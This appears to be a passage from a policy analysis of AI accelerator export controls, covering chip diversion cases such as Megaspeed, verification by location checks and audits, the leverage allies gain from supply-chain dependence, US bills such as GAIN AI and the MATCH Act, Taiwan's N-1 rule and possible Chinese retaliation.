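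The best-known suspected case of chip diversion is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business and quickly became one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get round the export controls. Singapore's police were also investigating the company. Megaspeed said it followed the law, and Nvidia said it had found no sign that chips had been diverted.

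The Megaspeed case is hard because much of what the company was doing may have been legal. It ran data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, where Chinese companies could lawfully rent accelerators at the time. An inspector could have found every chip in its rack while customers in Beijing or Shenzhen used the computing power. The November 2026 rule is meant to end this arrangement.

Prosecutors have brought charges over physical smuggling. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over about $390 million of servers that went on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia accelerators, some relabelled with the name of an invented company. In March 2026 the department charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro with diverting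 servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. They allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors.

These cases happened while Washington alone decided on licences, so sole American control does not guarantee against diversion. BIS has been short of staff for years, and in 2025 it had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia, so allied inspectors would help. But the cases also show that smugglers look for the jurisdiction with the weakest checks, and a joint system would fail if it let them choose it.

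Suppose four licensing offices each catch 98% of shell companies and the fifth catches 80%. If any office's approval is enough, a smuggler applies to the fifth and succeeds one time in five. If all five review every application, the smuggler has to fool all of them. This added protection is the reason to send every application to every member, though it is smaller than multiplying the five offices' miss rates would suggest, because the offices would partly rely on the same forged papers.

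### The checks that allies would have to run

Customer checks come first and matter most for rented computing power. The seller and the licensing offices need to know who ultimately owns the buyer, where its money comes from, and whether it has a building with enough electricity for the chips. A billion-dollar order from a young company with no track record should wait until someone has visited the company. Data centres then have to repeat the check on their own large customers. Ownership records are the weakest part of the check, because a nominee director in Singapore or Dubai costs very little and a company can be sold a week later.

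Location checks can show whether a chip is roughly where it should be. A trusted computer nearby sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that responds in 3 milliseconds is within 300 kilometres of the server checking its location. Diverting a chip from Europe to China would delay its response by tens of milliseconds, which is easy to measure, rather than the few microseconds Belfield gives. Telling northern Vietnam from southern China is harder, because the borders are close and networks are slow. The method also needs a secret key that nobody can copy out of the chip, and owners have to let the chip respond. A chip that does not respond may be in a smuggler's warehouse or just switched off. The check also cannot show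 who is using the chip remotely.

Audits need fewer visits than one might expect. If a share f of the accelerators at a site is missing and an inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 – (1 – f)ⁿ

If 5% of 20,000 accelerators are missing, an inspector who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of detecting the loss. The required sample rises to about 300 if only 1% are missing. The inspector has to choose the serial numbers on the day and make each chip answer a challenge, because a dummy server can carry a real chip's label. Audits detect diversion only after it has happened, so 1,000 chips missing from a site in Thailand may have been in use elsewhere for months before an inspector notices.

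Buyers will have to accept some outside inspection. A public computing centre would show foreign inspectors its racks and its list of large customers, but European privacy law limits what it may hand over. An auditor from the centre's own country could keep the customers' names and report only whether any are on the excluded list, provided the other members trust that auditor.

Members would trust one another's licensing offices more if they could check their work. Each year, two members could examine a third's office, reopen some of its approvals and visit the approved sites. A member that had let chips go missing would lose its vote until it fixed the problem, and its exporters would need a second member's approval in the meantime. This rule would have to apply to the United States too, where several of the smuggling cases began.

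## Bargaining from mutual dependence, and how other governments may respond

Washington is unlikely to let foreign officials examine its licensing decisions, or to limit its own veto, unless allies have something it wants. They have much to bargain with, because American chip designers depend on Dutch lithography machines, German mirrors, Japanese chemicals and Korean memory. But an allied government that tried to use this dependence to secure accelerators could hurt its own companies first, and it would be quarrelling with the country that helps defend it.

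### What each side could withhold

Companies rarely publish how much stock they hold, so most of the periods in this table are rough estimates:

| What allies supply | When a halt would start to hurt | Who would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Korean HBM | Weeks to three months | Nvidia, AMD and all their customers, including allied ones |
| Japanese photoresists and other chemicals | One to six months | Foundries and memory makers, then the chip designers they serve |
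| Servicing of ASML's machines | Weeks to months for the newest, 12 to 18 months for older ones | Plants in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States |
| Japanese chipmaking equipment | Months for spare parts, one to two years for new machines | The same plants |
| New ASML machines | One to two years, when new fabs would have opened | Companies that are expanding, such as TSMC, Intel and Micron |
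| Zeiss optics | Months at ASML, a year or more at its customers | ASML first |

A halt in Korean memory supply would hurt soonest. SK Hynix and Samsung make roughly four-fifths of the world's HBM, and even Micron, the American supplier, makes most of its memory chips in Taiwan and Japan. The 26 million high-end accelerators forecast for 2027 come to 500,000 a week. If four-fifths of them could not be made, chip designers could lose up to $14 billion in sales a week, at $35,000 per accelerator. The Korean companies would lose about $4 billion a week, at eight HBM stacks per accelerator and $1,300 per stack.

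Chemical shortages would follow soon after. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to pattern wafers, lasts only months, so fabs cannot store years of it. A helium shortage in 2026 showed how quickly such problems spread. Qatar, which produces 34% of the world's helium, halted production because of the Iran war, and by late March executives were reporting effects on technology supply chains, according to sources cited in the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026).

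Withholding maintenance for lithography machines would reduce chip output sooner than withholding new machines. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) estimates that yields at Chinese fabs would fall after 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. Those fabs use older machines. The newest machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, are more delicate, and ASML keeps staff permanently at customers' plants to look after them (Marijan, Pullen and colleagues, *When the chips are down*, 2024). Withholding a new machine in January 2027 might not reduce output until 2028, because the buyer would have spent the intervening months installing and testing it.

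The Netherlands could not easily aim such a ban at American companies. Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, so stopping deliveries to Arizona would leave its current production untouched. To hurt Nvidia, the Dutch would have to stop serving TSMC, which also makes chips for European designers.

American measures could hurt allies even faster. Suppliers can cut off cloud services and AI models within hours, and design software within days. Samsung and SK Hynix need regular visits from American toolmakers, and ASML needs light sources from San Diego. But accelerators already installed would keep running, so a halt in deliveries would mainly hurt new data centres and the researchers and companies waiting for them. South Korea, Japan and Germany also rely on American military protection, which they could not replace for many years.

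### Leicht's threat and Brookings' objection

In June 2026, days after Washington's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, Leicht proposed a "coercion shield" for his $500 billion AI project. If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, its members would restrict exports of EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian states had joined, memory. Nvidia, short of parts, would then press the White House to let the sales resume.

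Leicht thinks this is more promising than the usual idea of cutting off ASML's machines, because a whole coalition would carry out the threat instead of one small country, and because Nvidia depends on the goods much more directly than the US government does. The demand would also be modest, since Washington would only have to keep allowing sales. He expects American officials to feel far enough ahead to tolerate a European project rather than endanger their own supply.

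Leicht adds that allies might need a threat even though China has sometimes managed without one. American officials have hesitated to cut China off partly because that would push it to build its own chip industry, but few of them worry that Canada will do the same. He nevertheless calls the shield a highly risky bet, because the coalition would be using up its best bargaining asset on a single project.

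Brookings lists nearly the same goods in its September report on middle powers but draws the opposite conclusion. It says allies should not use these positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. In its view, mutual dependence should give both sides a reason for restraint, and allies should make that dependence "more visible, better organized, and less vulnerable to unilateral disruption".

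The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Brookings also relies on a possible allied response, though an unspoken one. Washington has a reason for restraint only if it thinks that allies might respond when pushed too far. A government that has made no public threat can back down without embarrassment, and American officials don't have to prove that they cannot be bullied. But when the threat is unspoken, officials in a hurry may not think about allies at all, as seems to have happened with Fable 5.

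### Would Washington believe the threat?

A threat to halt sales of Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably wouldn't be believable for an ordinary purchase. An order of 100,000 accelerators is worth about $3.5 billion, and halting sales for a single week would cost the Korean companies more than that. The threat is more believable for Leicht's project than for a ministry's computing centre, because his three million accelerators would cost $105 billion, equal to about 25 weeks of lost memory sales. But he doubts that South Korea would reliably join, and without it the coalition would lose the measure that would hurt soonest.

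Some measures would do allies very little harm. ASML's customers are already trying to order machines for 2029 and 2030, so if the Netherlands held back a machine meant for Intel, another company would buy it. But Intel would not feel the loss for a year or more. In general, measures that would hurt the United States sooner would also hurt the ally more.

European procedure adds to the delay. Since December 2023, the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument has allowed it to restrict exports to a country that uses trade pressure to force a policy change. The EU had not used it by the start of 2026, and an American licence refusal on security grounds might not count as coercion unless Washington attached a demand to it. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member governments then have about two more to decide by qualified majority. BIS can change its rules with immediate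 effect, so Europe could be short of chips and services for half a year before its own measures began.

American parts in allied machines also weaken the threat, though they don't remove it. Washington could block the light sources that ASML needs, which would stop most of ASML's production. It could also withdraw American engineers from Korean memory plants. But it cannot use its export rules to make ASML ship a machine to Arizona, because those rules can only block deliveries.

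Export curbs can also do lasting damage to a country's own exporters. Japan restricted sales of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour. The curbs closed no Korean plants and did not settle the dispute, but they hurt Japanese exporters because Korean companies looked for other suppliers. Korean imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, one of the chemicals, fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2022. EUV machines are much harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride, but a threat to withhold them would still give American companies a strong reason to pay for substitutes.

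Security is probably the biggest obstacle. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops and faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, so its government would be very unlikely to stop memory exports in a dispute over another country's data centre. Poland and the Baltic states, which depend on American forces to deter Russia, would probably vote against any European measure.

Leicht's plan also needs Nvidia to lobby successfully for the coalition. Nvidia has lobbied successfully for itself before. In 2025 it led a campaign, backed by the White House, that removed a bill it disliked from the annual defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A year later its position is weaker. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. He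 returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia still has support in the White House, but both parties in Congress want tighter controls.

Huang also told senators in December that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. He was under hostile questioning and talking mainly about China, but the remark should worry anyone who counts on Nvidia to advocate for foreign buyers. During a shortage, Nvidia can sell the chips from a blocked European order to another buyer the same week. If a coalition then cut off Nvidia's supply of parts, the company might well ask Washington to punish the coalition.

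### How Washington has pressed ASML

The long dispute over ASML's sales to China is the best evidence of what happens when Washington and the owner of a chokepoint disagree. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese companies turned to older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

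In October 2023 the United States began restricting two of these DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. Dutch MPs asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models and adopted the American wording in its own rules, as tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reports. The Dutch government regained the right to issue the licences, but accepted most of the American policy in order to do so.

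The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, goes further. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other equipment suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they didn't, BIS would extend American controls to their machines. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, argued against the bill in Washington in June and called his direct approach to Congress "exceptional", according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. In November the Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond American borders unacceptable. Germany is also worried because Zeiss makes the lenses and mirrors for ASML's machines, according to UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China*.

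China provided a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, though the company expects that share to fall to about a fifth this year. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing Chinese machines could cut revenue by 14–15%, or nearly €5 billion based on the 2025 figures.

By early December, congressional leaders had approved including the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress had yet to pass. Their one concession was to let companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission, instead of banning this outright. Eastland describes the change as a small win for equipment makers. Some of those companies are American, so the concession may not have resulted from Dutch diplomacy.

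In all that time, the Netherlands does not seem to have threatened to withhold any machines from American customers. A supporter of Leicht could fairly reply that the Netherlands was acting alone and defending sales to China that many allies also consider dangerous. A coalition denied chips for its own hospitals would have a better cause. Still, if the country with the strongest position in the supply chain has done no more than lobby for seven years, Washington has little reason to expect anything bolder from Canada or Australia.

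### Trading dependence for supply

Chatham House suggests that specialised countries negotiate formal partnerships in which they trade what they are good at for guaranteed long-term access to AI models or computing power. It also advises a country that aligns with a superpower to bargain when it joins, before it has given away what the other side wants.

South Korea may already have benefited from this kind of mutual dependence. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 accelerators to the Korean government and to companies including Samsung and SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix. Nvidia did not present the deal as payment for memory, and Korea is a good market regardless. But those accelerators need about two million stacks of HBM, and Nvidia's production depends on two Korean suppliers, which gives it a strong reason to maintain good relations with Korea.

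A memory contract could make the exchange explicit by requiring Nvidia and other designers to reserve 1% of the accelerators built with Korean HBM for buyers in South Korea, or about 208,000 accelerators in 2027. The memory makers would probably have to accept a slightly lower price, and their government could compensate them. The clause would reduce queue risk considerably, but it would not override a licence refusal, although Washington would have to consider that refusing might disrupt Nvidia's memory supply. It also would not help in a blockade of Taiwan, where most of the packaging takes place.

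Germany and the Netherlands have less to offer Nvidia directly, because Zeiss sells to ASML and ASML sells to foundries. The two governments could instead ask TSMC for wafers in return for early delivery of ASML's machines. ASML would have to agree, and its other customers would object. The plan would therefore work best for a small number of machines and a government that already has a chip design.

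### What Washington could do in return

Brookings expects even a carefully presented allied effort to provoke a reaction. It thinks Washington could attach conditions to GPU licences, tighten the terms for foreign users of American cloud services, use security ties to discourage participants, or impose tariffs. US officials could also make separate offers to individual members, and a purchasing pool can only partly prevent this.

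The tariffs would come under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president tax imports on national-security grounds. A tariff on HBM would achieve little, because most HBM goes to Taiwan for packaging. A tariff on cars would hurt much more. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to raise the rate on South Korean cars from 15% to 25% because the Korean parliament had not yet approved legislation for a trade deal. South Korea sells the United States about $30 billion of cars a year, so the increase would add about $3 billion a year in tariffs, nearly the price of 100,000 accelerators.

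Congress could pass a law requiring chip companies to serve American customers before foreign ones. It came closest with the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which Senator Jim Banks of Indiana championed. The first draft set this requirement for advanced AI chips, according to MacKenzie in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* noted that buyers in allied countries would also have to wait behind Americans.

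Accounts differ on what the Senate's October 2025 version of the GAIN AI Act required. MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, says it protected American buyers only against competition from customers in "countries of concern", such as China. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes a wider duty, under which companies selling abroad would have had to fill all outstanding American orders and could not have offered foreigners a better price. The House version of the defence bill did not contain the measure, and Nvidia's campaign kept it out of the final text.

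The GAIN AI Act would require a company seeking an export licence to certify that American buyers had a right of first refusal, after a public notice of at least 15 business days, according to ExecutiveGov. Suppose a Thai ministry spends six months negotiating for 10,000 accelerators that need a licence. The seller would then have to advertise the order for at least three weeks, and any American cloud company could take it. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that foreign buyers would enter every negotiation knowing they could lose the deal this way. A German ministry would avoid this risk only while its deliveries needed no licence, or if the law covered only countries of concern.

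The bills now before Congress are less dangerous to allied buyers. Senator Jim Banks (2026) says the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China already contains the core principles of GAIN AI. His new bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. A companion bill, the Chip Security Act, would affect allies more directly, because the Commerce Department would have to require a tracking mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Leaders of both chambers have cleared these two bills and the MATCH Act for the defence package.

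A broader law giving US buyers priority could still return. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and several incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate Nvidia and chip exports. Their main concern is China, but the 2025 draft showed how easily a bill aimed at Chinese customers can end up restricting all foreign ones. Allied embassies should therefore check whether each new bill applies only to "countries of concern".

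### Taiwan's consent

A government that buys directly from TSMC also depends on Taipei. Many Taiwanese believe in a "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for their chips discourages China from attacking and gives the United States a reason to help if China attacks anyway. The Global Taiwan Institute says the shield is neither why Taiwan remains independent nor why China wants to take it. But the belief still influences policy, because a Taiwanese government that lets too much production leave will face accusations of giving away the island's protection.

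Taiwan therefore tries to keep its newest processes at home. It relaxed its limits on TSMC's foreign plants in early 2025, then moved within months to write a limit into law. Under the "N-1" rule, TSMC may use abroad only processes at least one generation behind its best. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*, uncorrected violations can bring repeated fines of up to NT$10 million (about $308,000), which is very little for a company of TSMC's size. The government's power to reject or revoke TSMC's investments abroad is the stronger sanction. An ally that wants TSMC's most advanced chips will normally have to get them from Taiwan, even if it has paid for a fab at home.

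Washington, however, wants American plants to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of President Trump's term, a shift that Taiwanese officials have called impossible. Under a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and their government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit. The Stimson Center thinks these ties could strengthen the shield, but it also finds that Washington's forceful approach has reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States. European and Japanese buyers cannot offer comparable investment or military help, so Taipei is unlikely to side with them against Washington.

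Taiwan has also promised to bring its export rules closer to American ones. In October 2026 its economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that AI servers and the most advanced chips would join Taiwan's list of controlled goods, and that shipping restricted AI hardware to China would become a crime. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* quotes him linking some of the measures to commitments in the American trade deal. He gave no starting date. The measures are aimed at smuggling, but listing the goods will also give Taiwanese officials a legal basis for examining shipments to other countries.

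TSMC also screens orders itself. The Standard's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that after the November rule it began checking parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes, including for orders placed through European and Japanese firms. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays another outlet's report, which TSMC has not confirmed, that the company also held up shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it reviewed them. A buyer with a clean record could therefore lose weeks even if no government blocks its order.

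Taiwan once used chip exports in a diplomatic dispute. South Africa had been pressing it to move its representative office, in effect its embassy, out of the capital, Pretoria. On 23 September 2025, Taiwan announced that exporters would need approval to send 47 products to South Africa, including chips and memory. According to MyBroadband's *Good news about chip restrictions on South Africa*, this was the first time Taiwan had unilaterally imposed chip controls on a country. The rules were to start after 60 days, but Taiwan suspended them after two days, when South Africa asked for talks (Anews' *Taiwan says South Africa seeks talks on Taipei office in Pretoria* (2025)).

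The episode achieved little. Taiwan had sold South Africa only about $4 million of the listed goods in 2024. In July 2026 Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to protest 'Taiwan, China' name in South Africa's ETA system* reported that no talks had taken place, while UA.News' *Taiwan ignores South Africa's demand to move representative office from Pretoria* reported in November that negotiations had produced no breakthrough. The office remains in Pretoria, although South Africa still wants it to leave.

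The quick suspension suggests that Taipei is uneasy about using chips this way, perhaps because customers might start to doubt TSMC's reliability. A German or Japanese ministry is at little risk of being targeted at present. But a new European government could change its country's policy towards Taiwan while an order is in production. The contract's clause on licence refusal should therefore cover refusals by Taiwan as well as by the United States.

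### How China might respond

China can retaliate against almost any arrangement that excludes it. It produces about 98% of the world's gallium and 68% of its refined germanium, two metals used in chips, and has required export licences for both since 2023. Its germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. If allies joined a common licensing system or adopted the MATCH Act's restrictions, Beijing could tighten these controls further. IO+ notes that decrees Beijing issued in 2026 also allow it to severely punish foreign firms that drop contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. ASML might therefore have to choose between violating American and Chinese law.

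Beijing may also punish a country for getting too close to Taipei. After Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in November 2021, Chinese customs blocked Lithuanian goods and pressed multinational companies to drop Lithuanian suppliers. Taiwan responded with a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit, partly for chip projects. A public agreement between governments might provoke similar retaliation, though a ministry buying accelerators through an ordinary commercial contract with TSMC probably would not.

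China can offer its own chips when others withhold theirs. Daily Maverick's *Unforced error* (2025) reports that during the South African dispute, China's foreign ministry said it was ready to fill the gap and claimed that China already sold South Africa three times as many chips as Taiwan did. Most of those were probably ordinary chips for cars and appliances. An ally that accepted Chinese accelerators would face the American warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, and could lose access to Nvidia's.
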